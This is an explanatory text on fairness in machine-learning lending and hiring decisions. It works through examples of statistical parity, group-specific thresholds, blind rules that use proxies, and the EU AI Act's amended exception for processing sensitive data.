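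Algorithm 1 would miss this "improvement" because the learner has already discarded the less accurate classifier. The algorithm is therefore no longer guaranteed to find the lowest loss, which benefits group 2 in this case but not at higher weights. With *w* = 0.8, the best of the nine pairs is 50 and 40, which gives both groups an error rate of 18%, higher than either had before.

Dwork and colleagues compare this to a teacher who cannot bring a weaker group of students up to the level of a stronger one within a semester, and so teaches the stronger group badly until the results match. They accept that someone might still want such an objective when equality matters above all, and might prefer a lottery to any inequity. When *w* is exactly 1/2, the objective equals the larger of the two error rates, so the lender can reduce it only by reducing errors in the group with the higher rate.

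Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this kind of result levelling down and argue that it can happen without an extreme weight. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies some equality condition. Changing the least certain decisions in every group often satisfies the condition with the smallest loss of accuracy, but it also makes things worse for the group that was doing better.

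Suppose the lender in the nine-pair example must reject the same share of repayers in each group. When it approves 60 in group 1 and 30 in group 2, it rejects 13% of repayers in group 1 and 23% in group 2. Two pairs equalize the shares. If the lender approves 50 and 30, it rejects 23% of repayers in each group and makes 32 errors. If it approves 60 and 40, it rejects 13% in each group and makes 34 errors. A lender that picks the more accurate pair therefore equalizes the shares by rejecting six more repayers in group 1, without approving anyone new in group 2.

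Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum standards for every group instead of equality. If the lender may reject at most 15% of the repayers in either group, the best pair is 60 and 40. At a fixed number of approvals, more errors always mean more rejected repayers, so this objective is also monotonic. Theorem 2 therefore applies to it, but not to the equality condition.

Levelling down also occurs in real data with recorded race and sex. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested several fairness methods on four prediction tasks built from US census surveys. One method, which set a separate threshold for each group to equalize error rates, lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both for the population and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. Of the cases where this method narrowed a race or sex gap, only 1.7% stayed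 within one point of the original model's accuracy. The result shows that when a lender can set each group's threshold, the outcome depends heavily on the objective, but it should not count as evidence about parity because these thresholds aimed at equal error rates.

### The 2018 experiments

Dwork and colleagues tested decoupling on data from OpenML, a public repository. They report using 47 datasets and list 47 in an appendix, but in describing their method they say 45 remained after they discarded unsuitable ones. They had no access to sensitive attributes, so they converted features with several categories into yes-or-no ones and used the first yes-or-no feature in each dataset with at least 100 examples of each value as a stand-in. The stand-ins include an airline, the row of a white king and the top-left square of a board. Two are labeled "Sex", but Dwork and colleagues picked these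 by the same mechanical rule.

The learner was least-squares linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the outcome by minimizing squared errors. The objective was a balanced loss, the average of the two groups' mean squared errors, so that a group of 100 counted as much as a group of 10,000. The researchers compared their method with three baselines:

- a blind regression that did not have the stand-in attribute
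- a coupled regression that had it as one more input
- separate regressions, each trained only on its own group's data

The method trained a regression for each group but also used the other group's data, at a reduced weight that the researchers chose by testing on held-out examples. They report that the method improved performance on many datasets and reduced it on far fewer. When each regression used only its own group's data, the coupled regression did significantly better than the separate ones on a number of datasets.

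One safeguard is to let each group fall back on a pooled model. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* describes a system for medical and face images that compares each group's own model with the pooled model on validation data. In one version, the system keeps whichever does better for that group. This amounts to adding the pooled model to every group's list of candidates in Algorithm 1.

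The 2018 experiments tested only part of the procedure. The balanced loss has one part for each group and no term that compares them, so the best combination is the best regression for group 1 together with the best regression for group 2, and the joint search did not affect the results. The regressions also predicted numbers, so there were no selection rates to equalize and no thresholds to set. The results are some evidence that separate training with borrowed data can reduce prediction error, but no evidence about what happens when a lender uses the procedure to impose parity, or when the groups are men and women or racial groups.

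Wang and colleagues later prepared 40 OpenML datasets the same way, again with a stand-in attribute and with at least 8,000 examples per group. They compared separate classifiers with a group-blind one. Separate training brought little benefit on any dataset where the two groups' best classifiers mostly agreed, even though neither group was short of data. On two datasets the groups had similar inputs but quite different best classifiers, and the benefit there was large.

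## What changes when base rates differ

In the earlier example of a feature whose meaning reverses between groups, half of each group succeeded, so the most accurate separate classifiers satisfied parity without being required to. When base rates differ, the most accurate classifiers select a different share of each group, and a lender that wants parity has to accept some errors it could otherwise avoid.

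### The reversed feature with unequal base rates

Suppose group 1 makes up 80% of a lender's applicants. The feature *x* is positive for 60% of group 1, and those are the people who repay. In group 2, *x* is positive for 70%, but the people who repay are the other 30%. The base rates of repayment are therefore 60% in group 1 and 30% in group 2.

| Rule | Selected in group 1 | Selected in group 2 | Errors in group 1 | Errors in group 2 | Errors overall |
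|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best shared linear rule without group membership | 60% | 70% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Best shared linear rule with group membership | 60% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 6% |
| Separate rules | 60% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Separate rules with parity | 60% | 60% | 0% | 30% | 6% |

A lender that pools the groups and ignores membership approves everyone with a positive *x*, because that rule is correct for the larger group. Its selection-rate ratio is 60/70, or 0.86, which passes the four-fifths rule, but its decisions are wrong for every person in group 2. The separate rules make no errors, but they miss parity by 30 percentage points and have a ratio of 0.5, so an auditor who compared only selection rates would flag them and pass the pooled rule.

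Under parity, a lender with separate rules must approve the same share of both groups. If it approves 30%, it turns away half of group 1's repayers, or 30% of that group. If it approves 60%, it approves defaulters who make up 30% of group 2. At any share in between, both groups have errors, and the two error rates still add up to 0.30. Group 1 is four times as large, so the lender makes the fewest errors overall by approving 60% of each group.

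Parity therefore raises the overall error rate from 0% to 6%, still far below the pooled rule's 20%. The shared rule that uses group membership also has an error rate of 6%, but it rejects everyone in group 2, including the repayers, while the separate rules with parity approve all the repayers and some defaulters.

### The least error that parity allows

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that no classifier can do better than this total of 0.30. If a classifier satisfies parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

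$$e_1 + e_2 \ge |\pi_1 - \pi_2|$$

The proof starts from the earlier equation for a group's selection rate, which can be written as *s* − π = FP − FN, where FP and FN are the shares of the group that the lender wrongly approves and wrongly rejects. The error rate is FP + FN, which is at least as large as the difference between the two, and therefore

$$e \ge |s - \pi|$$

For example, a lender that approves 45% of a group in which 60% would repay must be wrong about at least 15% of the group. Under parity, *s* is the same in both groups, so

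$$|\pi_1 - \pi_2| \le |\pi_1 - s| + |s - \pi_2| \le e_1 + e_2$$

The proof holds for any classifier, so more data or a better model cannot avoid the bound. The bound also means that at least one group has an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates, which is 15% here. Looser versions of parity lower the bound by the difference they allow between selection rates. For instance, selection rates of 60% and 48% just satisfy the four-fifths rule and lower the bound to 0.18.

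The bound is less useful for estimating how much accuracy a particular lender would lose by adopting parity. It adds the two groups' error rates without weighting them by group size, so a total of 0.30 can mean an overall error rate of only 6%. It is also a minimum for all errors, including those the lender would have made without parity. In the search over nine pairs of classifiers, which also used base rates of 60% and 30%, the best pair without parity already had error rates that added up to 0.30, and parity raised the total to 0.42.

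Unequal base rates also bring parity into conflict with equal error rates. If *r* is the share of repayers it approves and *f* the share of defaulters, then

$$s = f + \pi(r - f)$$

If *r* and *f* are the same in both groups and the lender approves repayers more often than defaulters, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher selection rate. The selection rates can be equal only if *r* equals *f*. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, describe a bank with 6,000 mortgage applications from experienced workers, a third of whom repay on time, and 2,000 from young workers, a tenth of whom do. The bank selects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the others in each group. This satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds, but the bank could have done the same by choosing applicants at random. Bargh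 and colleagues recommend comparing base rates before relying on parity.

### Why parity leads to group-specific thresholds

Many rules satisfy parity, including lotteries, so a lender still has to find the best one. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) solves this problem for courts that decide which defendants to detain before trial, and the same reasoning works for loans.

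Suppose a loan breaks even when the chance of repayment is *c*. The lender's expected profit from approving someone whose chance is *p* is then proportional to *p* − *c*. With no fairness requirement, the lender should approve everyone whose *p* is at least *c*, so the threshold is the same for every group.

Under parity, the lender has to approve the same share of each group. Suppose it approves an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying and rejects someone from the same group with a 70% chance. If it swaps the two decisions, the group's approval rate doesn't change and the lender expects 0.2 more repaid loans. It can keep swapping decisions this way until everyone it approves in a group is at least as likely to repay as everyone it rejects. It is then using a threshold for that group, and the two groups' thresholds will usually differ.

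The lender must also choose what share of each group to approve. With two equally large groups, approving one more person from each is worth the sum of their chances of repaying, minus 2*c*. The lender should stop when this reaches zero, which happens when the average of the two thresholds equals *c*. A lender that breaks even at 0.6 might therefore use thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5. If the number of loans is fixed, the best rule under parity still has a threshold for each group. The proof assumes that scores vary smoothly, and a lender with many tied applicants may have to choose among them by lot.

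Statistical parity can require different thresholds even when base rates are the same. If everyone in one group has a 50% chance of repaying, and the other group is split evenly between people at 90% and people at 10%, both base rates are 50%. But a lender with a 60% threshold would approve nobody in the first group and half of the second. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the same point with two simulated groups that have equal average risk but different spreads. The effect of requiring parity therefore depends on the whole distribution of scores, not just their average, the base rate.

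They also estimated the effects of equal detention rates from the records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. If a court detained the riskiest 30% of defendants using a single threshold, it would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. If it detained 30% of each group instead, 17% of those detained would be people the single threshold would have released, and violent crime by released defendants would rise by an estimated 9%.

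The swapping argument also holds when selection rates differ between groups. Whatever rate a lender sets for each group, it should select the best applicants in that group. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) uses this to show that group-specific thresholds remain the most accurate rule when the law limits the difference between selection rates or, like the four-fifths rule, sets a minimum ratio between them.

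Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extend the result to every efficient compromise between a lender's profit and a wide range of fairness measures. A compromise is efficient if no other rule improves profit or fairness without worsening the other. They find that if the measure counts how much a decision helps or harms each applicant, the efficient rule for a group can be to approve people *below* a certain score and reject those above it. This never happens when the measure is the difference in selection rates.

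### An example with 900 loans

In this example, a lender has money for 900 loans and receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in A | Applicants in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 300 |
| Base rate | 62% | 42% |

The next table compares three ways of making the loans. The last column shows profit as the number of repaid loans minus twice the number of defaults, assuming that a default loses twice what a repaid loan earns.

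| Rule | Loans in A | Loans in B | Selection-rate ratio | Repaid | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.7 | 600 | 300 | 0.5 | 710 | 330 |
| Ratio of at least 0.8 | 500 | 400 | 0.8 | 690 | 270 |
| Parity | 450 | 450 | 1 | 680 | 240 |

To move from the single threshold to parity, the lender refuses 150 applicants in A who have a 70% chance of repaying and approves 150 in B who have a 50% chance. Each swap reduces the expected number of repaid loans by 0.2, for a total of 30. Repayments fall by 4%, but profit falls by 27% because each lost repayment is also an additional default. Satisfying the four-fifths rule costs the lender two-thirds as much as full parity.

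The outcome depends heavily on the fixed number of loans. If the lender could make fewer, its most profitable choice under parity would be to approve 300 people in each group, for a profit of 300, and group B would gain no loans, as in the first lending example. An employer with a set number of vacancies cannot respond by hiring fewer people, so a parity requirement is more likely to shift jobs from one group to the other than it is to shift loans.

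A score of 0.7 means the same thing in both groups, so training a separate model for each would not change the rankings. Only the thresholds need to differ between groups, whereas the reversed feature required separate rankings.

These figures also cover only one round of lending. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) models what happens when the same people apply again. Repaying a loan raises a person's score, defaulting lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. Approving people just below the break-even point costs the lender almost nothing at first, and those who repay return as better customers. A slightly lower threshold for the disadvantaged group can therefore reduce the lender's later losses. The lender may also raise the other group's threshold to reach parity, in which case it benefits only if the gain from one group outweighs the loss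 from the other.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the model on US credit scores. Giving fairness a small weight was a poor choice after deployment, because some larger weight was at least as good for both the lender and fairness, and better for one of them.

This is less encouraging for the 150 people in B with a 50% chance, who are well below the break-even point of two-thirds. In the model, a loan raises an applicant's expected score only if the chance of repaying exceeds

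$$\frac{\text{fall after a default}}{\text{rise after a repayment} + \text{fall after a default}}$$

If a default lowers a score by twice as much as a repayment raises it, borrowers' average score falls when fewer than two-thirds of them repay. The applicants in group B who gain loans through parity would repay less often than that, so their average score would fall.

### Fair affirmative action

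In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork and colleagues also consider how to impose parity when one group is less likely to qualify. In their example, an advertiser shows a loan offer with good terms to people with higher credit scores and an offer with worse terms to everyone else. A protected group S makes up a tenth of the population. The figures for 1,000 people are:

| | Higher scores | Lower scores |
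|---|---|---|
| S | 10 | 90 |
| Everyone else | 810 | 90 |

The advertiser treats people with similar scores alike, which satisfies the paper's condition for individual fairness. But 90% of group S see the worse offer, compared with 10% of everyone else. An advertiser hostile to S could replace that offer with an insulting message and drive away nearly all of S while keeping most of its other customers.

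If the advertiser had to satisfy both parity and the individual condition, it would need to treat low scorers in S much like high scorers elsewhere. It would also have to treat low scorers elsewhere the same way, because they resemble those in S. It would therefore treat almost everybody alike, regardless of score.

"Fair affirmative action" keeps parity and still requires similar treatment for similar people within group S and within the rest of the population. Similar treatment across the two groups becomes a goal instead of a strict requirement.

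1. Match the members of S to members of the other group, so that S as a whole is spread evenly over that group. Keep the total distance between matched people as small as possible, and give similar members of S similar matches.
2. Find the best fair rule for the other group, taking into account the effects on S. Each member of S then gets the same chance of approval as the people they were matched with.

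Parity follows because S is spread evenly over the other group, and so has the same average chance of approval.

In the example with 900 loans, suppose the distance between two people is the number of bands between their scores. One way to match B to A is by rank. The best 300 applicants in B, with chances of 0.9 and 0.7, match the 300 people in A at 0.9, and all of them get loans. The next 300 in B, with chances of 0.5 and 0.3, match the people in A at 0.7. The lender has loans left for half of these 600 people and chooses by lot.

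This gives each group 450 loans, and 670 of the 900 are repaid, compared with 680 under group-specific thresholds. Fewer are repaid because the lottery now gives loans to some people in B at 0.3 ahead of others at 0.5.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, under this method, the lender's average departure from treating similar people in different groups alike is no larger than the average distance between matched people. Groups with similar scores therefore need little preferential treatment, while groups that are far apart may need a lot. The matching also guards against deliberately choosing the weakest members of S, because pairing strong members of S with weak members of the other group would increase the total distance.

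### A planner who values equity

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a decision maker who wants to help a disadvantaged group should not leave group membership out of the model, even if leaving it out seems fairer. In their view, a preference for equity should change how the decision maker uses predictions, for instance by setting different thresholds for each group, but should not change the predictions themselves.

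Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, develop the argument formally. A planner has a fixed number of places to fill and gives a success in group B a weight of ψ, compared with 1 for a success in A. The value of selecting someone is the weight times the person's chance of success, and the planner selects the people with the highest values. This amounts to two thresholds:

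$$p \ge t \ \text{ in group A}, \qquad p \ge \frac{t}{\psi} \ \text{ in group B}$$

The weight affects only the thresholds. Whatever its value, the planner wants the most informative estimate of *p* and should therefore let the model use group membership. The planner can ignore that distinction if it turns out to be useless, but cannot recover it if the model never made it.

With the reversed feature, for example, a planner who cannot see applicants' group membership could still give the loans to the wrong people, however much weight they put on group 2. In an empirical example on college admissions, Kleinberg and colleagues found that including variables such as race could improve both equity and efficiency.

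The argument supports group-specific thresholds more strongly than it supports parity. In the example with 900 loans, a planner who values a repaid loan in B at less than 1.4 times one in A would keep the single threshold, because the extra repaid loans in B would not justify the additional defaults. At exactly 1.4, a 50% chance of repayment in B is worth as much as a 70% chance in A, and parity is one of several equally good choices. Just above 1.4, the planner would approve everyone in B with a 50% chance, which gives B 500 loans and A 400. With smoother scores the jump would be smaller, but the planner would still choose parity only at a particular weight.

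Rambachan and colleagues show that the result holds when base rates differ, and even when labels are biased, as long as the data still contain some information about the true outcome. They assume society agrees on what that outcome should be. They also assume the planner makes the decisions, which is rarely true of lending or hiring.

Private firms may not share the planner's aims, and some may want to discriminate. Rambachan and colleagues recommend letting these firms use any predictive input, including group membership, but only if they disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule. Their analysis of private firms leaves out the case for preferential treatment because it assumes that the regulator wants only to limit discrimination and that people with the same characteristics have the same average outcomes in both groups.

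### When equal risks get unequal answers

Applicants in A with a 70% chance of repaying have an obvious complaint about group-specific thresholds. Under parity, the lender refuses half of them but approves everyone in B with the same chance, and most of those in B with a 50% chance. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that a single threshold satisfies an important idea of equality, because it holds everyone to the same standard. Parity generally requires a lender to give up the single threshold.

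*On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* proves a version of this complaint for numerical predictions. If the original predictions violate parity, the most accurate way to correct them, even partly, conflicts under mild assumptions with a strict requirement of similar treatment. That requirement is that two people with the same original prediction get the same outcome, whatever their groups, but the correction moves their predictions in different directions if they belong to different groups.

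A weaker version of the requirement allows limited differences in how similar people are treated, and some partial corrections can satisfy it. This might help a lender that sets interest rates, where the difference could be small, but it does little for an applicant who is denied a loan.

One reply is that the two applicants may not have equal risks. *Case Study* (2020) describes a project with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office to choose people for social services that might keep them from reoffending. The model's list of the 150 people at highest risk included too few of the Hispanic people who went on to reoffend, so the researchers explored slightly different thresholds for each racial and ethnic group.

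They point out that a person's estimated risk depends on the information the model uses. An agency could instead choose a less informative model that happened to give more equal results, but this would make the same trade-off less visibly, by ignoring information about individuals for the sake of equity. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts the less informative model but objects to the thresholds, though it doesn't answer someone who objects to both.

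A single threshold also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release all white defendants. In both racial groups, 20% of defendants would reoffend, and the official detains anyone whose estimated risk is at least 30%. The official uses prior arrests to separate Black defendants with a 40% risk from those with a lower risk, but ignores prior arrests for white defendants and gives them all a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but only Black defendants go to jail. A single threshold is therefore fair only if the scores use the available information equally well for each group.

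Lipton and colleagues defend group-specific thresholds because, within each group, people with a higher chance of success are always chosen before those with a lower chance, which some other methods of reaching parity do not ensure. The lender can also promise that nobody in the disadvantaged group will lose a loan they would have received under the single threshold, and the best rule will still consist of thresholds. In the example with 900 loans, all 300 people in B who originally qualified remain approved, but the lender now refuses 150 people in A, and neither point helps them.

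Dwork and colleagues suggest a more basic reply, which is that the distance between people may itself need correcting. If members of S had less access to good schools, their records may understate what they could achieve, and the strongest of them may resemble the strongest members of the other group more than their scores indicate. A university that can develop a student's talent over several years has good reason to take this seriously. A lender would find this defence harder to use, because if the scores in the example are right, half of the newly approved applicants in B will default, whatever the reason for their low scores.

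## Seeking parity without using group membership in the decision

A lender that is not allowed to set a different threshold for each group can still use group membership while building its model. It looks up each past applicant's group and searches for a rule that would have approved the same share of each group. The finished rule does not use group membership as an input, so two new applicants with the same inputs have the same chance of approval.

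Lipton and colleagues call these methods disparate learning processes. The one they test, by Zafar and colleagues, trains a classifier while limiting the correlation between its output and group membership. The method uses correlation as a proxy for the gap in selection rates, which is awkward to minimize directly because it changes only when somebody crosses the threshold. Other methods alter the training data or adjust the scores of a trained model.

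Methods that seek parity without using group membership in the decision seem to protect the lender against claims of both disparate treatment and disparate impact. But the decision rule still has to bring the groups' selection rates together in some other way.

### The 900 loans under a group-blind rule

Suppose the lender with money for 900 loans may look only at an applicant's repayment band. It can approve everyone in a band, nobody, or a share chosen by lot, but it has to treat A and B alike within the band. This is one of the best rules that satisfy parity:

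| Chance of repaying | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Share approved | Loans in A | Loans in B | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 100 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 200 | All | 300 | 200 | 350 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 200 | A quarter | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 200 | All | 100 | 200 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 300 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | | 450 | 450 | 490 |

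Under the blind rule, borrowers repay 490 loans, compared with 680 under group-specific thresholds. A lottery would produce nearly as many repayments as the blind rule. Of the 2,000 applicants, 1,040 would repay, so 900 loans made at random would produce 0.45 × 1,040 = 468 repayments on average.

The rule rejects the safest applicants because three-quarters of them belong to A. Approving the whole top band would give A 200 more loans than B, and the lender could offset this only by lending in the two lowest bands, where B has more applicants. Of the ways to balance the groups, approving everyone at 0.7 and everyone at 0.3 has the highest repayment rate. A has 100 more applicants than B at 0.7 and 100 fewer at 0.3, and 55% of the 800 loans are repaid. Approving everyone at 0.9 and everyone at 0.1 also balances the groups, but only 50% of those loans are repaid, the same rate as in the middle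 band.

The lender could therefore give its last 100 loans to an eighth of the top band and an eighth of the bottom band, instead of a quarter of the middle band, and still have 490 loans repaid in total. None of the best rules approves more than an eighth of the top band.

The lender still needs two-thirds of its loans to be repaid to break even, but no rule that satisfies parity and uses only the band can achieve a repayment rate above 55%. The lender would lose 330 with the rule in the table, compared with earning 240 with group-specific thresholds. Under these constraints, a lender free to choose how many loans to make would make none, which also satisfies parity.

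Relaxing parity to the four-fifths rule helps somewhat. The lender can then make 500 loans in A and 400 in B by approving everyone at 0.7, 40% of those at 0.9 and 80% of those at 0.3. This gives 566 repaid loans, compared with 690 with group-specific thresholds.

### How a blind rule estimates group membership

A real lender has more information about an applicant than one number, and recent work describes how the best blind rule uses the rest. In *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025) express the search for the best rule as a linear programme. The lender chooses a probability of approval for each kind of applicant to minimize its losses while respecting limits such as parity. The same programme works whether or not group membership is an input.

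Its solution amounts to adjusting each applicant's score and approving everyone above a cutoff, with a lottery only for ties. For two groups of equal size, a blind lender uses

$$\text{adjusted score} = p - \lambda\,(a - b)$$

where *p* is the applicant's chance of repaying, and *a* and *b* are the chances that someone with the same inputs belongs to A or to B. The number λ is as large as it needs to be to equalize the selection rates. In the example with 900 loans, λ is 0.8 and the cutoff is 0.5.

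| Chance of repaying | Share of the band in A | Adjustment | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 75% | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 60% | −0.16 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 33% | +0.27 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 25% | +0.40 | 0.50 |

Applicants at 0.3 now rank highest because they are likely to belong to B. The three bands at exactly 0.50 are tied, so the lender can choose among them for its last 100 loans.

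A rule that officially ignores group membership therefore depends on an estimate of it. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove a similar result for numerical predictions such as salaries and describe it as an indirect form of disparate treatment. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (November 2026) covers the best rules under parity both with and without group membership at the time of decision. In both cases, the lender needs group membership in its training data. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) notes that without this data the problem is very different and the lender may have to infer the groups first.

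Divol and Gaucher also show that a blind predictor cannot reach parity without changing the order of people within groups. Their proof assumes that the original predictions violate parity and that no applicant's inputs reveal their group with certainty. Suppose a corrected predictor satisfied parity and kept the order within each group. People at the same rank in A and B, such as the two medians, would then get the same corrected prediction. But a blind predictor that keeps the order can give the same corrected prediction only to people whose original predictions were also the same. The original predictions would therefore have matched at every rank and already satisfied parity, contrary to the assumption.

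### What a proxy is worth

Suppose the lender also learns whether each applicant lives in the north or the south of a city. Most members of group A live in the north, and the same proportion of group B live in the south. Once the lender knows an applicant's band, knowing the district does not help predict repayment.

| Share of each group living in its usual district | Loans repaid under the best blind rule with parity |
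|---|---|
| 50% | 490 |
| 60% | About 576 |
| 80% | About 660 |
| 100% | 680 |

At 50% the district gives no information about the group, but at 100% it identifies the group with certainty, so the lender can set one threshold for the north and another for the south and make exactly the same decisions as with group-specific thresholds. Lipton and colleagues make the general point that if some calculation *g*(*x*) recovers the group from the permitted inputs, any rule *f*(*x*, group) can be rewritten as *f*(*x*, *g*(*x*)). They consider the second version no less legally suspect than the first.

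They add that parity gives developers a reason to collect inputs that predict group membership, even if those inputs do not predict the outcome. The district in the example is such an input, and at 80% it is worth about 170 repaid loans to the lender. In real lending, ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can also reveal group membership, according to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), which proposes a way to detect proxies.

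An imperfect proxy saves loans but harms some people who don't live where their group usually does. At 80%, the best rule approves all 200 southern applicants with a 50% chance of repaying, 40 of whom belong to A. It refuses about four-fifths of northern applicants with a 70% chance, including about 32 of the 40 who belong to B. Those 32 would have received loans under a single threshold, but a policy meant to help their group refuses them because they live among members of A.

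The lender also has to estimate these probabilities from data, and λ multiplies its mistakes about group membership. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, study how large λ can get when the lender must approve nearly equal shares of each group's repayers. If the rule can use group membership, λ stays below a fixed limit however small the permitted gap. If the rule is blind, λ grows in inverse proportion to the gap in some populations, so reducing the gap from ten percentage points to one can make λ ten times as large. They conclude that a very strict requirement may leave a blind classifier with no meaningful ability to predict. Their detailed bounds cover this requirement, not parity, but the formula for the best rule has the same form in both cases.

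### Hair length and graduate admissions

Lipton and colleagues show the reordering in a simulation of hiring. They generated data for 2,000 people, about half of them women, and based past hiring decisions only on years of work experience. Men averaged 11 years and women 5, so employers had hired far more men. The data also recorded hair length. Women had longer hair on average, but hair length had played no part in hiring.

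In a simulation by Lipton and colleagues, Zafar and colleagues' method nearly equalized the hiring rates by favouring people with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience who would have been hired under the earlier practice, while several men benefited from having long hair. Lipton and colleagues concede that no employer would knowingly use hair length, and intend the simulation only to show how the mechanism works.

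Their second test used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. Faculty reviewers had judged which applicants were above the bar, and the shares of men and women who met it were within one percentage point of each other. To imitate a history of discrimination, the researchers changed 25% of the positive labels for women to negative ones. They trained models on half of the applications and tested them on the other half.

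The other inputs, such as country of origin and areas of interest, gave only weak clues to gender. A model predicting gender from them would rank a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man only 59% of the time. The blind method still relied on these clues. It rejected 43 people whom the unconstrained model would have admitted, including five women whose other characteristics were more typical of men.

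The unconstrained model had a selection-rate ratio of 71.4%. The blind method raised this to 77.6%, its maximum. At the same accuracy, separate thresholds for each gender reached 78.3%. That difference of 0.7 percentage points is small and would hardly justify a legal risk. More importantly, the separate thresholds could raise the ratio to about 100% with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

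Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The blind method raised the ratio on three of them and lowered it on two. These are two of the results:

| Prediction | Groups compared | Unconstrained: ratio, accuracy | Blind method: ratio, accuracy | Group-specific thresholds at the blind method's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer leaves | Married and unmarried | 49%, 0.80 | 84%, 0.79 | 100.2% |
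| Credit card default | Women and men | 88%, 0.82 | 85%, 0.74 | 100.0% |

The ratios here compare how often the model predicts that someone will leave or default, so being selected is not a benefit. On the credit data, the blind method made both the ratio and the accuracy worse. Lipton and colleagues attribute failures of this kind to the method's approximation, so another blind method might do better. But it could not outperform group-specific thresholds, which are the most accurate way to reach any given pair of selection rates.

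### How much other methods change the order

Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, measured how much seven common fairness methods reorder people. Some of these methods use group membership at the time of decision. They compared each method's ranking with that of an ordinary neural network using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other.

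Adversarial debiasing trains a classifier while penalizing it if a second model can guess a person's sex from its predictions. On US census income data, the Kendall's tau between its rankings and the original ones was 0.78 among women and 0.81 among men. A tau of 0.78 means that about 11% of all pairs of women switched order. Another method, which converts the data into a form meant to hide group membership, produced rankings almost unrelated to the original ones, with taus of 0.002 among women and 0.034 among men. Group-specific thresholds left the order within each group unchanged.

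Some of this reordering might have occurred without any fairness requirement, because retraining alone can change a neural network's rankings. Goethals and colleagues also used default settings for their models, so a developer who tuned them might change the rankings less.

They think the members of a group should be reordered if biased labels have put them in the wrong order. They prove that if the bias leaves the order within each group intact, the best fair decisions use a separate threshold for each group. In their example, women earn 10% less than equally capable men at every level of education. A model trained on those earnings underrates all women by the same proportion, so a threshold 10% lower for women corrects the error completely.

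The admissions test is an example. The researchers chose at random which labels to change, which reduced every woman's chance of a positive label by the same proportion and did not change the women's ranking relative to each other. The blind method's rejection of the five women therefore can't be justified as a correction to that ranking.

A developer who believes the ranking within a group is wrong needs better evidence about the people in it, such as a feature that means something different for that group. A parity method that doesn't use group membership in the decision moves people up or down according to how much they resemble the other group, which may be unrelated to the errors in their scores.

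### What European law allows

A lender needs to know which groups past applicants belonged to in order to train a blind rule for parity, or just to measure each group's selection rate. In the European Union, data protection law can make this difficult because it forbids processing special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin and health, unless an exception applies. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act created an exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems, roughly the companies that develop them, process such data to detect and correct bias. The Act's high-risk uses include recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness.

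Article 10(5) no longer exists. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted it and moved the exception to a new Article 4a. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Providers of high-risk systems may still process special categories of data only where this is strictly necessary, and only if they meet all of these conditions:

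- other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be effective
- the provider limits re-use of the data and protects it, for example with pseudonyms
- only authorized people have access
- no other party receives the data or gains access to it
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends
- its records explain why it needed the data

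The main change is who can use the exception. Article 4a extends it to deployers of high-risk systems (the organizations that use them) and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A bank that buys its credit model from another company can now use data on ethnic origin to look for bias in its own decisions, but it is not allowed to pass that data to the seller. The extension does not require anyone to check for bias.

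According to National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies advised in January 2026 that such processing should still be allowed only when strictly necessary. The final text keeps that standard for everyone who uses the exception. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, nevertheless says in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards on special categories of data.

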